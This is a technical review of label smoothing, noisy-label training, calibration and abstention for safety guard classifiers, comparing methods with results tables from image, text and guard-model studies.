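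This mechanism applies to errors that mostly affect one class. If both classes had equal error rates, the boundary would stay at the midpoint even with hard labels. The image experiments used equal error rates, so their gains probably came from reduced memorisation instead. Lukasik and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are more complex in deep networks than in their linear example.

### Negative smoothing

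Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that wrong labels already smooth the data and that developers may need to undo some of this. Suppose a classifier would work best at smoothing level ε* if all its labels were correct. If labels in both classes are wrong at rate e, smoothing by ε gives a total of e + (1 − 2e)ε. Setting this equal to ε* gives the level to use:

ε = (ε* − e)/(1 − 2e)

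If ε* is 0.05 and 2% of labels are wrong, the best smoothing level is 0.031. If 5% are wrong, hard labels are best. At the 16% error rate estimated above for safety data, the formula gives ε ≈ −0.17, so the targets become 1.17 and −0.17. Wei and colleagues call this negative label smoothing. If ε* is zero, the method is identical to backward correction.

With 10% wrong labels and ε = −0.125, for example, the average slope for unsafe prompts is s − 1, the same as with correct hard labels. But the loss has no lower bound, so a network that can memorise individual examples can keep reducing it by fitting both correct and wrong labels ever more confidently. In one test of negative smoothing, Wei and colleagues estimated an average loss of about −61,900. They found it helped to start with ordinary cross-entropy and switch to negative smoothing later, because networks tend to learn the easy and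 correctly labelled examples first.

The results on Splice, a small dataset, show how test accuracy changed as the share of wrong training labels grew. The values of ε are for the two-class case.

| ε | Targets | Correct labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 98.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 97.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 87.8% | 80.0% |
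| 0 | 1 and 0 | 97.6% | 94.8% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 and −0.2 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| −4 | 5 and −4 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 91.5% | 84.5% |

At ε = 0.1, ordinary smoothing never changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Strong negative smoothing lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the labels were correct and raised it by 3.9 points when 40% were wrong. The trend agrees with the formula, but the size of the best smoothing level does not. Even with 40% wrong labels, the formula gives no value below −2 unless ε* is itself negative, but the best result came at −4, the most extreme level tested.

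On CIFAR-10, both positive and negative smoothing could help. With 20% wrong labels, accuracy was 85.1% with hard labels, 87.1% at a mixing weight of α = 0.4 and 88.9% at α = −6. The formula cannot explain why both directions beat hard labels, so smoothing must have affected training in other ways. With 60% wrong labels, smoothing at α = 0.4 reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 74.2%, while α = −6 raised it to 77.4%. In their CIFAR experiments, Wei and colleagues trained both from scratch and from a network already trained with cross-entropy, and reported the better result.

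Ordinary smoothing did better than negative smoothing in one setting that may resemble safety data more closely. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong and the error pattern depended on the class, accuracy was 90.5% with ordinary smoothing, 89.7% with the best negative level and 88.3% with hard labels. The formula also assumes equal error rates in both classes. If 10% of unsafe prompts and 2% of safe ones had the wrong label, a full correction would shift the two targets by different amounts, to 1.11 for prompts labelled unsafe and −0.02 for those labelled safe.

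### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Other methods have since outperformed both kinds of smoothing on these image benchmarks. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, ordinary smoothing reached 75.0% accuracy and negative smoothing 77.8%. Early-learning regularization, which aims to stop the model from memorising wrong labels, reached 88.9%.

Another approach uses a loss that random label errors do not distort. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, explain that a loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant. For two classes, the absolute error has this property, since it is 1 − s for the label "unsafe" and s for "safe". If labels are wrong at rate e, the average loss for an unsafe prompt is

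(1 − e)(1 − s) + es = (1 − 2e)(1 − s) + e

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, the expected absolute error is the original loss multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. The multiplier is positive for any e below 0.5, so the best score stays the same. This does not hold for cross-entropy. However, networks are hard to train with absolute error, and Hu and Ma show that some losses designed for wrong labels still allow memorisation late in training.

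Recent experiments use labels from human annotators as well as random flips. On the least accurate set of human labels for CIFAR-10, models trained with Hu and Ma's losses reached about 82% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for cross-entropy. Their CIFAR comparisons include neither ordinary nor negative smoothing, and all their experiments use images.

### A guard model trained on corrupted labels

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* randomly flips the training labels of a guard model, LeanGuard, at increasing rates. LeanGuard is a text classifier with 395 million parameters that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It was trained in one pass over 127,465 conversations. The experiment also included T5, a smaller language model trained to output the verdict as text.

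The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged items that belong to the class with the share of the class that the model flags.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every additional 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.55. With 10% flipped, LeanGuard still matched the 82.05 scored by GuardReasoner-1B, a larger guard model trained on the original labels.

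LeanGuard's standard recipe uses plain cross-entropy on hard labels, without label smoothing. A separate version with smoothing scored an F1 of 82.88 on the original labels, while the standard version averaged 82.90 over three runs, so smoothing made no measurable difference. The paper reports no results for the smoothed version on corrupted labels and therefore does not show whether smoothing would have reduced the drop in F1 caused by corruption.

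A simpler explanation for LeanGuard's resilience is that random flips at equal rates do not move the ideal boundary at a threshold of 0.5, and a single training pass gives the network little chance to memorise wrong labels. However, with 30% of labels flipped, the ideal scores run only from 0.3 to 0.7, so a system that blocks at 0.9 might block almost nothing even though F1 at 0.5 has barely fallen. Random flips are also a milder test than labels from annotators who consistently apply a different policy.

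### Votes as targets

Uniform smoothing gives a clear case and a borderline case the same target. If several judges have labelled each example, developers can instead use the share of them that called it unsafe as the target. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that detects jailbreaks developing over several turns of a conversation. Three classifiers judge each turn, and the target is the share that flag it as harmful.

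| Votes, harmful to harmless | Majority label | Uniform smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0–3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The choice between uniform smoothing and vote shares matters in *SafeDream* because the system converts each turn's score to a logit, subtracts a baseline and sums the results until they reach an alarm level. Under uniform smoothing, turns with votes of 3–0 and 2–1 would both have a target logit of 2.94 and add equally to the total. With vote shares as targets, the 2–1 turn has a target logit of only 0.69. The 3–0 turn has no finite target logit, so vote shares alone do not prevent extreme scores in unanimous cases. A developer could combine the two methods, which at ε = 0.05 would give target probabilities of 0.95 for the 3–0 turn and 0.65 for the 2–1 turn.

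Three votes are also a small sample. If 80% of all possible judges would flag a turn, three random judges vote 3–0 to flag it about 51% of the time and 2–1 about 38% of the time. Over many such turns, the average vote share is 0.80, but the average majority label is 0.90. Majority labels therefore make the judges seem more certain than they are. Vote shares avoid this bias, but they cannot reveal mistakes that all the judges share, a particular risk when the judges are models trained on similar data.

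Yan and colleagues report that their system raises an alarm more than one turn before the language model complies with a harmful request. They credit this mainly to a component that simulates how the conversation might continue, so the result is weak evidence about the value of vote shares. A direct test would compare the same classifier trained on majority labels, uniformly smoothed labels, vote shares and, as a control like the one suggested for *DeepTrust*, the average vote share of each majority class.

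### Teacher scores and retrieval scores

When each example has only one label, a second model can provide graded targets. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the scores of a teacher network. *DeepTrust* used a related method, mixing hard labels with a random forest's scores.

A teacher's scores carry little graded information if hard-label training has made them extreme. Teacher logits of 14 and 2 correspond to scores of 0.999999 and 0.88. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the second score to 0.73, but the first stays above 0.999.

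Smoothing a teacher's training labels can help the student when many of those labels are wrong. In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments with 20% wrong labels, smoothing the teacher's labels at α = 0.1 raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.4% to 87.0% with ResNet-32 and from 78.0% to 87.1% with ResNet-56. On CIFAR-100 the gains were only 0.5 and 1.3 points. With correct labels, however, Müller and colleagues found that smoothing improved the teacher but made the student worse. Whether to smooth the labels for a guard model's teacher may therefore depend on how accurate they are.

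Label relaxation, which Hanselle and colleagues describe, replaces the single target with a range and needs neither votes nor a teacher model. For an unsafe example and a limit of 0.05, any score from 0.95 to 1 has zero loss, while a lower score incurs a penalty. Uniform smoothing would push a clear case with a score of 0.99 back towards 0.95, but label relaxation doesn't. It still treats clear and borderline cases alike, because the range is the same for every unsafe example.

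Penha and Hauff (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Label Smoothing*, compare uniform smoothing with targets that vary by example. Their two-class text task is to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Search systems often pick non-relevant training documents that share words with the query, and each already has a retrieval score. For these documents, they mix the label with the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of with the constant 0.5 used in uniform smoothing.

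They measured how often BERT ranked the relevant document first among ten candidates. In both smoothing methods, training switched to hard labels partway through.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Retrieval scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL, passages | 59.9% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| QQP, similar questions | 59.5% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| MANtIS, conversation responses | 60.9% | 60.7% | 60.9% |

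Smoothing with retrieval scores beat uniform smoothing on all three datasets, but by at most 0.3 points. The choice of non-relevant documents could matter far more. When Penha and Hauff chose these documents at random and smoothed throughout training, accuracy on TREC-DL fell from 38.5% to 30.4%. With documents that shared words with the query, it fell only from 56.8% to 56.4%, and on QQP it rose from 58.1% to 59.3%. Penha and Hauff suggest that smoothing works better when the two classes are similar, because it then softens mistakes that are easier to make. By analogy, uniform smoothing may suit a safety dataset full of near misses, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", better than one whose safe examples are mostly ordinary conversation.

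## Experiments on calibration

Label smoothing lowers expected calibration error (ECE) when a network is overconfident and often raises it when the network is already well calibrated. Large image networks are usually overconfident, but fine-tuned text classifiers can be nearly calibrated when trained on hard labels. Temperature scaling often calibrates scores at least as well as label smoothing on inputs similar to the training data.

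### Early results on images and translation

Müller and colleagues trained three kinds of network, once with hard labels and once with label smoothing, then measured ECE on held-out data. They also applied temperature scaling to the hard-label versions, dividing every logit by a number T.

| Task and network | Hard labels | Hard labels with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
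| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (α = 0.1) |

In each case, smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error, and temperature scaling removed slightly more. Müller and colleagues did not tune α extensively on ImageNet, so another value might have narrowed the gap.

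"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" describes the good calibration as surprising, because smoothing pulls the training examples of each class into a tight cluster, which suggests that the network is equally confident about all of them. On validation images the clusters spread out towards the centre, so confidence still varied from image to image.

Although label smoothing lowered the translation model's ECE, the smoothed model had a higher (worse) cross-entropy on the true words than the hard-label model at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried.

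### How temperature scaling works

A developer first trains the classifier with hard labels and keeps some labelled examples out of training. The classifier then computes a logit for each of these examples. The developer divides the logits by different values of T and keeps the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out labels. This search is fast because the network doesn't have to run again. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, searched in steps of 0.01. After the search, the system divides every logit by the chosen T before it applies the sigmoid.

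Suppose every held-out logit is either 4 or −4, so the confidence is always 98.2%, but only 90% of the verdicts are right. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.20, so the best temperature T is 4/2.20 = 1.82. If accuracy later drops to 80% on new traffic, the scaled logit should be 1.39. A developer with labels for a sample of that traffic can simply raise T to 2.89, whereas changing the smoothing parameter ε requires training the classifier again.

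Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs and every verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but developers who use another threshold must convert it to keep the same verdicts. Label smoothing changes the model's weights, so it can alter both the ranking and the verdicts.

The main drawback of temperature scaling is that it needs held-out data. In *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021) set aside 15% of their training images to fit T. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 trained on the remaining images was 70.9% accurate, compared with 73.7% for one trained on all of them. Choosing ε also takes validation data, but the developer can add those examples back for the final training run. The developer can't do the same after fitting T, because a temperature that suits one trained network may not suit the next.

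### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, and tested them on data from the training source and from a different source. In their two-class task, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training pairs came from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the shifted test used pairs of tweets. Their smoothing setting of 0.1 lowers the correct class's target probability by the full 0.1, so ε = 0.1 here. The table gives ECE averaged over five runs, with T fitted on Quora data.

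| Model and test data | Hard labels | Hard labels, scaled | Smoothing | Smoothing, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Quora | 2.71% | 0.97% | 6.33% | 8.16% |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 2.33% | 0.88% | 6.11% | 8.69% |
| BERT, Twitter | 8.51% | 7.15% | 6.30% | 5.78% |
| RoBERTa, Twitter | 9.55% | 7.86% | 8.91% | 5.31% |

On Quora, smoothing more than doubled the expected calibration error (ECE). It also raised ECE in the paper's other two tasks, which have three and four classes, when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On data from other sources, smoothing lowered ECE in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was on HellaSWAG, where smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE from 11.93% to 2.14%. In this test, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence, and RoBERTa trained with hard labels was right only 42% of the time.

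*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) credits Desai and Durrett with showing that temperature scaling and label smoothing both improve calibration on language-understanding tasks. Desai and Durrett's results support this claim for label smoothing only on shifted data.

Smoothing improved calibration in the image networks but worsened it in BERT, because BERT had little overconfidence to correct. With hard labels, ResNet-56 had an ECE of 15%, while BERT had an ECE of less than 3% on Quora. In theory, smoothing makes an ideal classifier with error rate R underconfident by ε(1 − 2R), which is 8 points at 90% accuracy and ε = 0.1. BERT's ECE with smoothing was 6.33%, not far below that.

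Temperature scaling also works less well when the data shift. The best temperature for BERT was 1.34 on Quora and 2.91 on Twitter, so the value fitted on Quora corrected only a small part of the overconfidence on tweets. A developer who expects a shift but has no labels from the new source may therefore do better with label smoothing, although refitting the temperature takes less work once those labels are available.

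### Instruction-tuned language models

Many guard models start from a language model trained to follow instructions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that this training makes models markedly overconfident. They trained three models on three instruction datasets, with hard labels and with smoothing at α = 0.1. The table gives ECE with and without smoothing on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

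| Training data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Tulu3Mixture | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. ECE also fell in every comparison on two other benchmarks. However, the paper's HellaSWAG results for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B after training on Alpaca are identical, which looks like a copying error.

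In LLaMA3, the benefit was clear at 8 billion parameters but much weaker at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the model's prediction entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens. The bound rises with vocabulary size and falls as the model's internal feature vector gets longer. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore has less room to become overconfident, and smoothing doesn't correct underconfidence. Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this account easily, because it is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it gained the most on MMLU. Huang and colleagues attribute that gain partly to a built-in cap on its logits.

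These gains may not carry over to a guard model. On MMLU the models answered 53% to 65% of questions correctly, while a guard model may be right on nearly all of its ordinary traffic. Smoothing over the whole vocabulary also leaves the targets for "yes" and "no" almost hard relative to each other, so any improvement in a score that compares only those two tokens would have to come from a side effect of training. The main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which might have calibrated the hard-label models just as well.

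### How the best ε depends on the error rate

A network that fits its training data closely may give nearly every new input a confidence of about 1 − ε, however often it is wrong. The table shows the resulting values of confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Accuracy | Hard labels, confidence near 1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
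|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +1 | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| 95% | +5 | +4 | 0 | −5 |
| 90% | +10 | +9 | +5 | 0 |
| 80% | +20 | +19 | +15 | +10 |

In this simple case, the best ε equals the error rate. Consider a classifier that scores everything near 0.95 or 0.05. If it is 99% accurate on familiar traffic and 80% accurate on shifted traffic, it is underconfident by 4 points on familiar traffic and overconfident by 15 points on shifted traffic. If the traffic is split evenly between the two, overall accuracy is 89.5%. An ε of 0.105 would then bring the overall ECE to zero, but the classifier would be underconfident by 9.5 points on familiar traffic and overconfident by 9.5 points on shifted traffic.

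In an experiment by Hanselle and colleagues, the benefit of label smoothing depended strongly on the data used to choose the smoothing level. They trained a model on comparisons of helpfulness to predict which of two responses people prefer, then tested it on comparisons of harmlessness. With hard labels, ECE on the harmlessness data was 8.1%. Smoothing reduced it to 6.7% when they chose the level on helpfulness data, and to 2.4% when they chose it on one half of the harmlessness data and tested on the other half. However, the model got almost half of the harmlessness preferences wrong, so good calibration here mostly meant a confidence near 50%.

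A developer rarely knows in advance how the data will shift, but choosing the smoothing level on related examples can help. Hanselle and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other distortions. ECE was 15.9% with hard labels, 14.0% when they chose the smoothing level on clean images, and 11.3% when they chose it on groups of distortions other than the one tested. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, had a lower ECE than smoothing in both cases, with 10.7% when tuned on clean images and 9.8% when tuned on other distortions.

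Choosing the smoothing level ε for accuracy can make calibration much worse. Lienen and Hüllermeier trained VGG16, an image network, on CIFAR-10. With hard labels, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.1%. With label smoothing, ECE was 2.8% when they chose ε for low ECE, but 14.8% when they chose it for high accuracy.

Heavy smoothing used as a defence against attacks can also make a classifier underconfident on ordinary text. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews at ε = 0.225, its average confidence in the errors that TextFooler caused fell from 78% to 64%. But the ideal confidence at that level of smoothing is at most 77.5%, and the model was 92% accurate on unaltered reviews. If its scores stayed in the ideal range, it was underconfident on those reviews by at least 14 points.

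### Smoothing and temperature scaling together

Combining label smoothing with temperature scaling has brought little benefit on in-distribution data. Müller and colleagues found that changing the temperature of their smoothed translation model made its calibration worse, because the model was already well calibrated. On CIFAR-10, *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) found better calibration with smoothing at 0.05 than with hard labels, but temperature scaling calibrated the hard-label networks at least as well.

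Desai and Durrett's results on Quora are harder to explain, since temperature scaling raised the smoothed models' ECE to 8.16% and 8.69%. Choosing T with the true labels should have reduced the models' underconfidence or, at worst, left T at 1. If the smoothed models were as accurate as the hard-label ones, a perfect fit to the smoothed targets would have given ECEs of 8.1% and 8.2%. Desai and Durrett may therefore have chosen T with smoothed labels. Developers who combine label smoothing with temperature scaling should fit T to the original labels.

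Even a well-fitted temperature cannot fully undo smoothing. At ε = 0.05, an ideal classifier gives a score of 0.941 to an input with a true risk of 99%. A temperature of 0.60 restores that score to 0.99, but it gives an input with a true risk of 80% a score of 0.88. Applying the inverse of the score map, (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), to each original score s would correct both.

### Label relaxation

Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed label relaxation, with its range of acceptable scores, because any single smoothed target is somewhat arbitrary and a more confident prediction may be closer to the truth. If α is the most probability that the wrong class may receive, the loss for an unsafe example is zero when s is at least 1 − α, and otherwise

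L = (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/s) + α ln(α/(1 − s))

This is the smoothed loss at ε = α, shifted down so that its minimum is zero and kept flat above the target.

The flat part of the loss matters less when identical prompts have conflicting labels. Suppose α is 0.05 and, of 100 identical prompts, 99 are labelled "unsafe" and one is labelled "safe". Above a score of 0.95, the loss on the 99 "unsafe" labels has no slope, but the loss on the "safe" label still pushes the score down. The slopes balance at 0.941, the same score that ordinary smoothing gives. With two classes and unlimited data, relaxation therefore has the same ideal score as smoothing for every true risk strictly between 0 and 1. Any advantage of relaxation must come from limited training data, where most inputs appear only once and so have only one label.

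Lienen and Hüllermeier compared the methods on three image networks. The table gives ECE averaged over five runs, with the strength of each method chosen for low ECE.

| Data and network | Hard labels | Hard labels, scaled | Smoothing | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
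| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 19.6% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 12.6% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 22.9% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 8.5% |

Relaxation had a lower ECE than smoothing in five of the six cases, and a lower ECE than temperature scaling in four. Smoothing was more accurate than relaxation in all six, by at most 0.8 points. Relaxation's calibration gains were clearest with 100 classes and small on CIFAR-10.

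Relaxation's advantage over smoothing may disappear with two classes. In Hanselle and colleagues' preference task, relaxation had an ECE of 7.3% when they chose its strength on helpfulness data, compared with 6.7% for smoothing. When they chose it on harmlessness data, both methods had an ECE of 2.4%.

### Calibration when unsafe content is rare

ECE weights each bin by its number of inputs, so many harmless prompts can hide serious errors on the few unsafe ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, a classifier that gives every prompt a score of 0.01 has an ECE of zero but detects none of the unsafe prompts.

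A more realistic classifier might flag 150 prompts with a score of 0.95, of which only 75 are unsafe. It gives the other 9,850 a score of 0.0025, and 25 of them are unsafe, which matches the score almost exactly. The ECE is 0.015 × 0.45, or about 0.7%, even though only 50% of the flagged prompts are unsafe, rather than 95%. Root mean square calibration error, which Huang and colleagues also report, gives more weight to large gaps and is 5.5% here.

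Per-class calibration measures the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for inputs the classifier calls unsafe and those it calls safe. This keeps opposite errors from cancelling. For example, a classifier might flag 100 prompts and pass 100, all with 90% confidence, and be right on 80 of the flagged prompts and all of the passed ones. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, so the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is overconfident by 10 points on flagged prompts and underconfident by 10 points on passed ones.

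Temperature scaling cannot correct this bias towards one class, because a logit of 0 stays at 0 for any T. Platt's sigmoid has a second parameter, a constant added to the logit. In the example with 150 flags, multiplying every logit by 0.67 and subtracting 1.97 corrects both groups. The flagged prompts then score about 0.5, so this correction, unlike temperature scaling, can change verdicts at that threshold.

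Smoothing can make scores for rare harms badly misleading even when ECE looks acceptable. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, the average ideal score at ε = 0.05 is 0.059. Over 10,000 prompts, the scores add up to an estimated 590 unsafe prompts, almost six times the actual 100. The ECE in this case can be at most about 5%.

Per-class figures are reliable only when the test set has enough flagged prompts. A test set of 1,000 prompts with the same mix would contain about 15, and the share of those that are unsafe could vary by about 25 percentage points either way by chance. Developers can add more unsafe examples, but they must then reweight the results to match real traffic.

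Calibration can be checked more directly when several annotators label each prompt. In *probly*, a software library for measuring uncertainty, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use annotators' votes to approximate the true class probabilities. If 12 of 20 annotators call a prompt unsafe and the classifier scores it 0.95, the score is probably too high for that prompt, even if the scores in its bin are correct on average.

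## Experiments on out-of-distribution flagging and abstention

In image networks, label smoothing makes confidence less reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions, even when it improves accuracy and calibration. A few small two-class tests show the same effect on abstention, but they used far stronger smoothing than developers normally choose. A fix that works for image networks fails on a classifier with a single logit.

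### Scores for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Developers usually compute a warning score from the classifier itself and use it to flag unfamiliar inputs or to abstain on ordinary ones that are hard to judge.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its verdict, also called the maximum probability.

The energy score combines all the logits. For K classes with logits v₁ to v_K, it is

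ln(e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_K))

and a higher value counts as more familiar. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (6, 2, 0) and another the logits (3, −1, −3). The maximum probability is 0.98 for both, but the energy scores are 6.02 and 3.02. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the maximum probability ignores.

Feature-distance detectors compare an input's features with those of the training examples. Some measure the distance to the nearest training examples. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusting for how much the features vary in each direction.

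A score that finds errors well can still be poor at finding unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on image networks in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Simple probability scores were the best at catching misclassified images, but the best score for unfamiliar images depended on the type of network and on how different the images were from the training data.

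### Weaker detection at every smoothing level

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) found that label smoothing made unfamiliar images harder to detect at every smoothing level they tested. They trained an image network on each of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then measured how well it distinguished that dataset's test images from images in other collections, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

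AUROC fell further as the mixing weight α increased. On all three datasets, the α with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) also improved accuracy, but AUROC was already lower than with hard labels. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply at higher values of α. A developer who checked only accuracy and ECE would miss the drop in AUROC. The paper shows the size of the drops only in charts and does not specify which score was used to compute AUROC.

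Lee and Cheon explain the result by comparing label smoothing with outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a network to predict a uniform distribution on known outliers. Label smoothing mixes the same uniform distribution into the labels of familiar images. In effect, it trains the network to treat familiar images a little like outliers, which makes the two groups harder to separate.

They also showed that soft labels do not have to cause this damage. They applied outlier exposure to a teacher network, then trained a student, without any outliers, on the teacher's scores for familiar images. The student detected unfamiliar images about as well as the teacher. When the teacher had trained on one set of outliers, its AUROC for handwritten digits was 84.3% and the student's was 91.0%. On CIFAR-100, the student was 76.8% accurate, compared with 75.6% for its teacher and 76.6% for a network trained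 on hard labels.

These results suggest that the uniform target causes the harm. It is unclear whether a teacher could pass on as much information with two classes. In a ten-class problem, a soft label can show which wrong classes an image resembles. A two-class label has only one free number, so the teacher can only place some prompts closer to 0.5 than others.

### More errors among the most confident verdicts

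Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested abstention on much larger tasks. They trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S-16 on ImageNet, and trained DeepLabV3+ to label every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Within each task, they changed only the smoothing level between training runs.

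They plotted risk, the error rate on the inputs the classifier accepts, against coverage, the share of inputs it accepts instead of abstaining. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at full coverage. As the classifier abstained more often, hard labels soon gave a lower error rate than smoothing, and stronger smoothing performed worse.

The difference was largest where the system could tolerate few errors. At a risk of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero, so a reviewer would have had to handle almost every image. In one street scene, both versions of the network mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the hard-label network had low confidence there while the smoothed one was highly confident.

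Unfamiliar images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then kept the 10% (about 9,090 images) on which each network was most confident. The table shows how many of these each network misclassified.

| α | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ResNet-50, error rate | ViT-S-16, photographs | ViT-S-16, sketches | ViT-S-16, error rate |
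|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 90 | 35 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 158 | 102 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 196 | 161 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 254 | 294 | 6.0% |

With label smoothing at the usual α = 0.1, ResNet-50 made confident errors almost three times as often as with hard labels. It accepted 1,666 sketches instead of 1,148 and misclassified 17.8% of them instead of 6.4%. The sketches show known classes in an unfamiliar style, so the nearest equivalent for a guard model would be a known kind of harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

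Developers can also inherit this problem from a published model. Earlier benchmarks found that some very accurate image networks were surprisingly poor at abstention. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of several of these networks, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. Papers on ImageNet networks sometimes do not mention smoothing because it is a common default.

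### Why the ranking gets worse

In an ideal two-class classifier, smoothing brings every score closer to 0.5 without changing how inputs rank by confidence. The damage must therefore come from inputs on which the trained classifier is not close to the ideal.

Xia and colleagues compare the slopes of the smoothed and hard-label losses. If a prediction has probability P of being wrong, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

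α(1 − P − 1/K)

With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push from smoothing is 0.099 for a prediction that is 99% likely to be right and 0.030 for one that is 30% likely to be right. It therefore holds back the first prediction about three times as strongly as the second.

For two classes, the same formula becomes ε(1 − 2P). The difference between a certainly right and a certainly wrong verdict is 2ε, or α, about the same as with 1,000 classes, so the imbalance remains.

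Suppose two prompts both score 0.90 partway through training, but one has a true risk of 0.95 and the other 0.30. With hard labels, the average slopes are −0.05 and +0.60, so training raises the logit of the riskier prompt and lowers that of the safer one. At ε = 0.05, the slopes are −0.005 and +0.58, so training still corrects the safer prompt's score almost as quickly but barely raises the riskier prompt's score.

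Measurements on the ImageNet networks fit this explanation. Among test images with the same maximum probability, smoothed networks had higher top logits on their errors than on their correct predictions. In networks trained with hard labels, the two were about equal. However, the formula describes a push during training and cannot predict how much worse abstention will be after training.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) call the same imbalance "error amplification" in *MaxSup*. When a network misclassifies an image, smoothing pushes down the logit of the true class even though a wrong class already has a higher logit. Their alternative, MaxSup, pushes down the highest logit, whether or not the prediction is correct.

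With two classes, smoothing adds ε times the logit to the hard-label loss, with the logit signed so that positive values favor the correct class. MaxSup instead adds ε|z|, where z is the logit. For an unsafe prompt misclassified as safe with a logit of −2, the slope of the loss is −0.88 with hard labels and, at ε = 0.05, −0.83 with smoothing and −0.93 with MaxSup. All three push the logit toward the correct class. Smoothing makes this correction about 6% weaker, which is a modest effect, although it has been called amplification.

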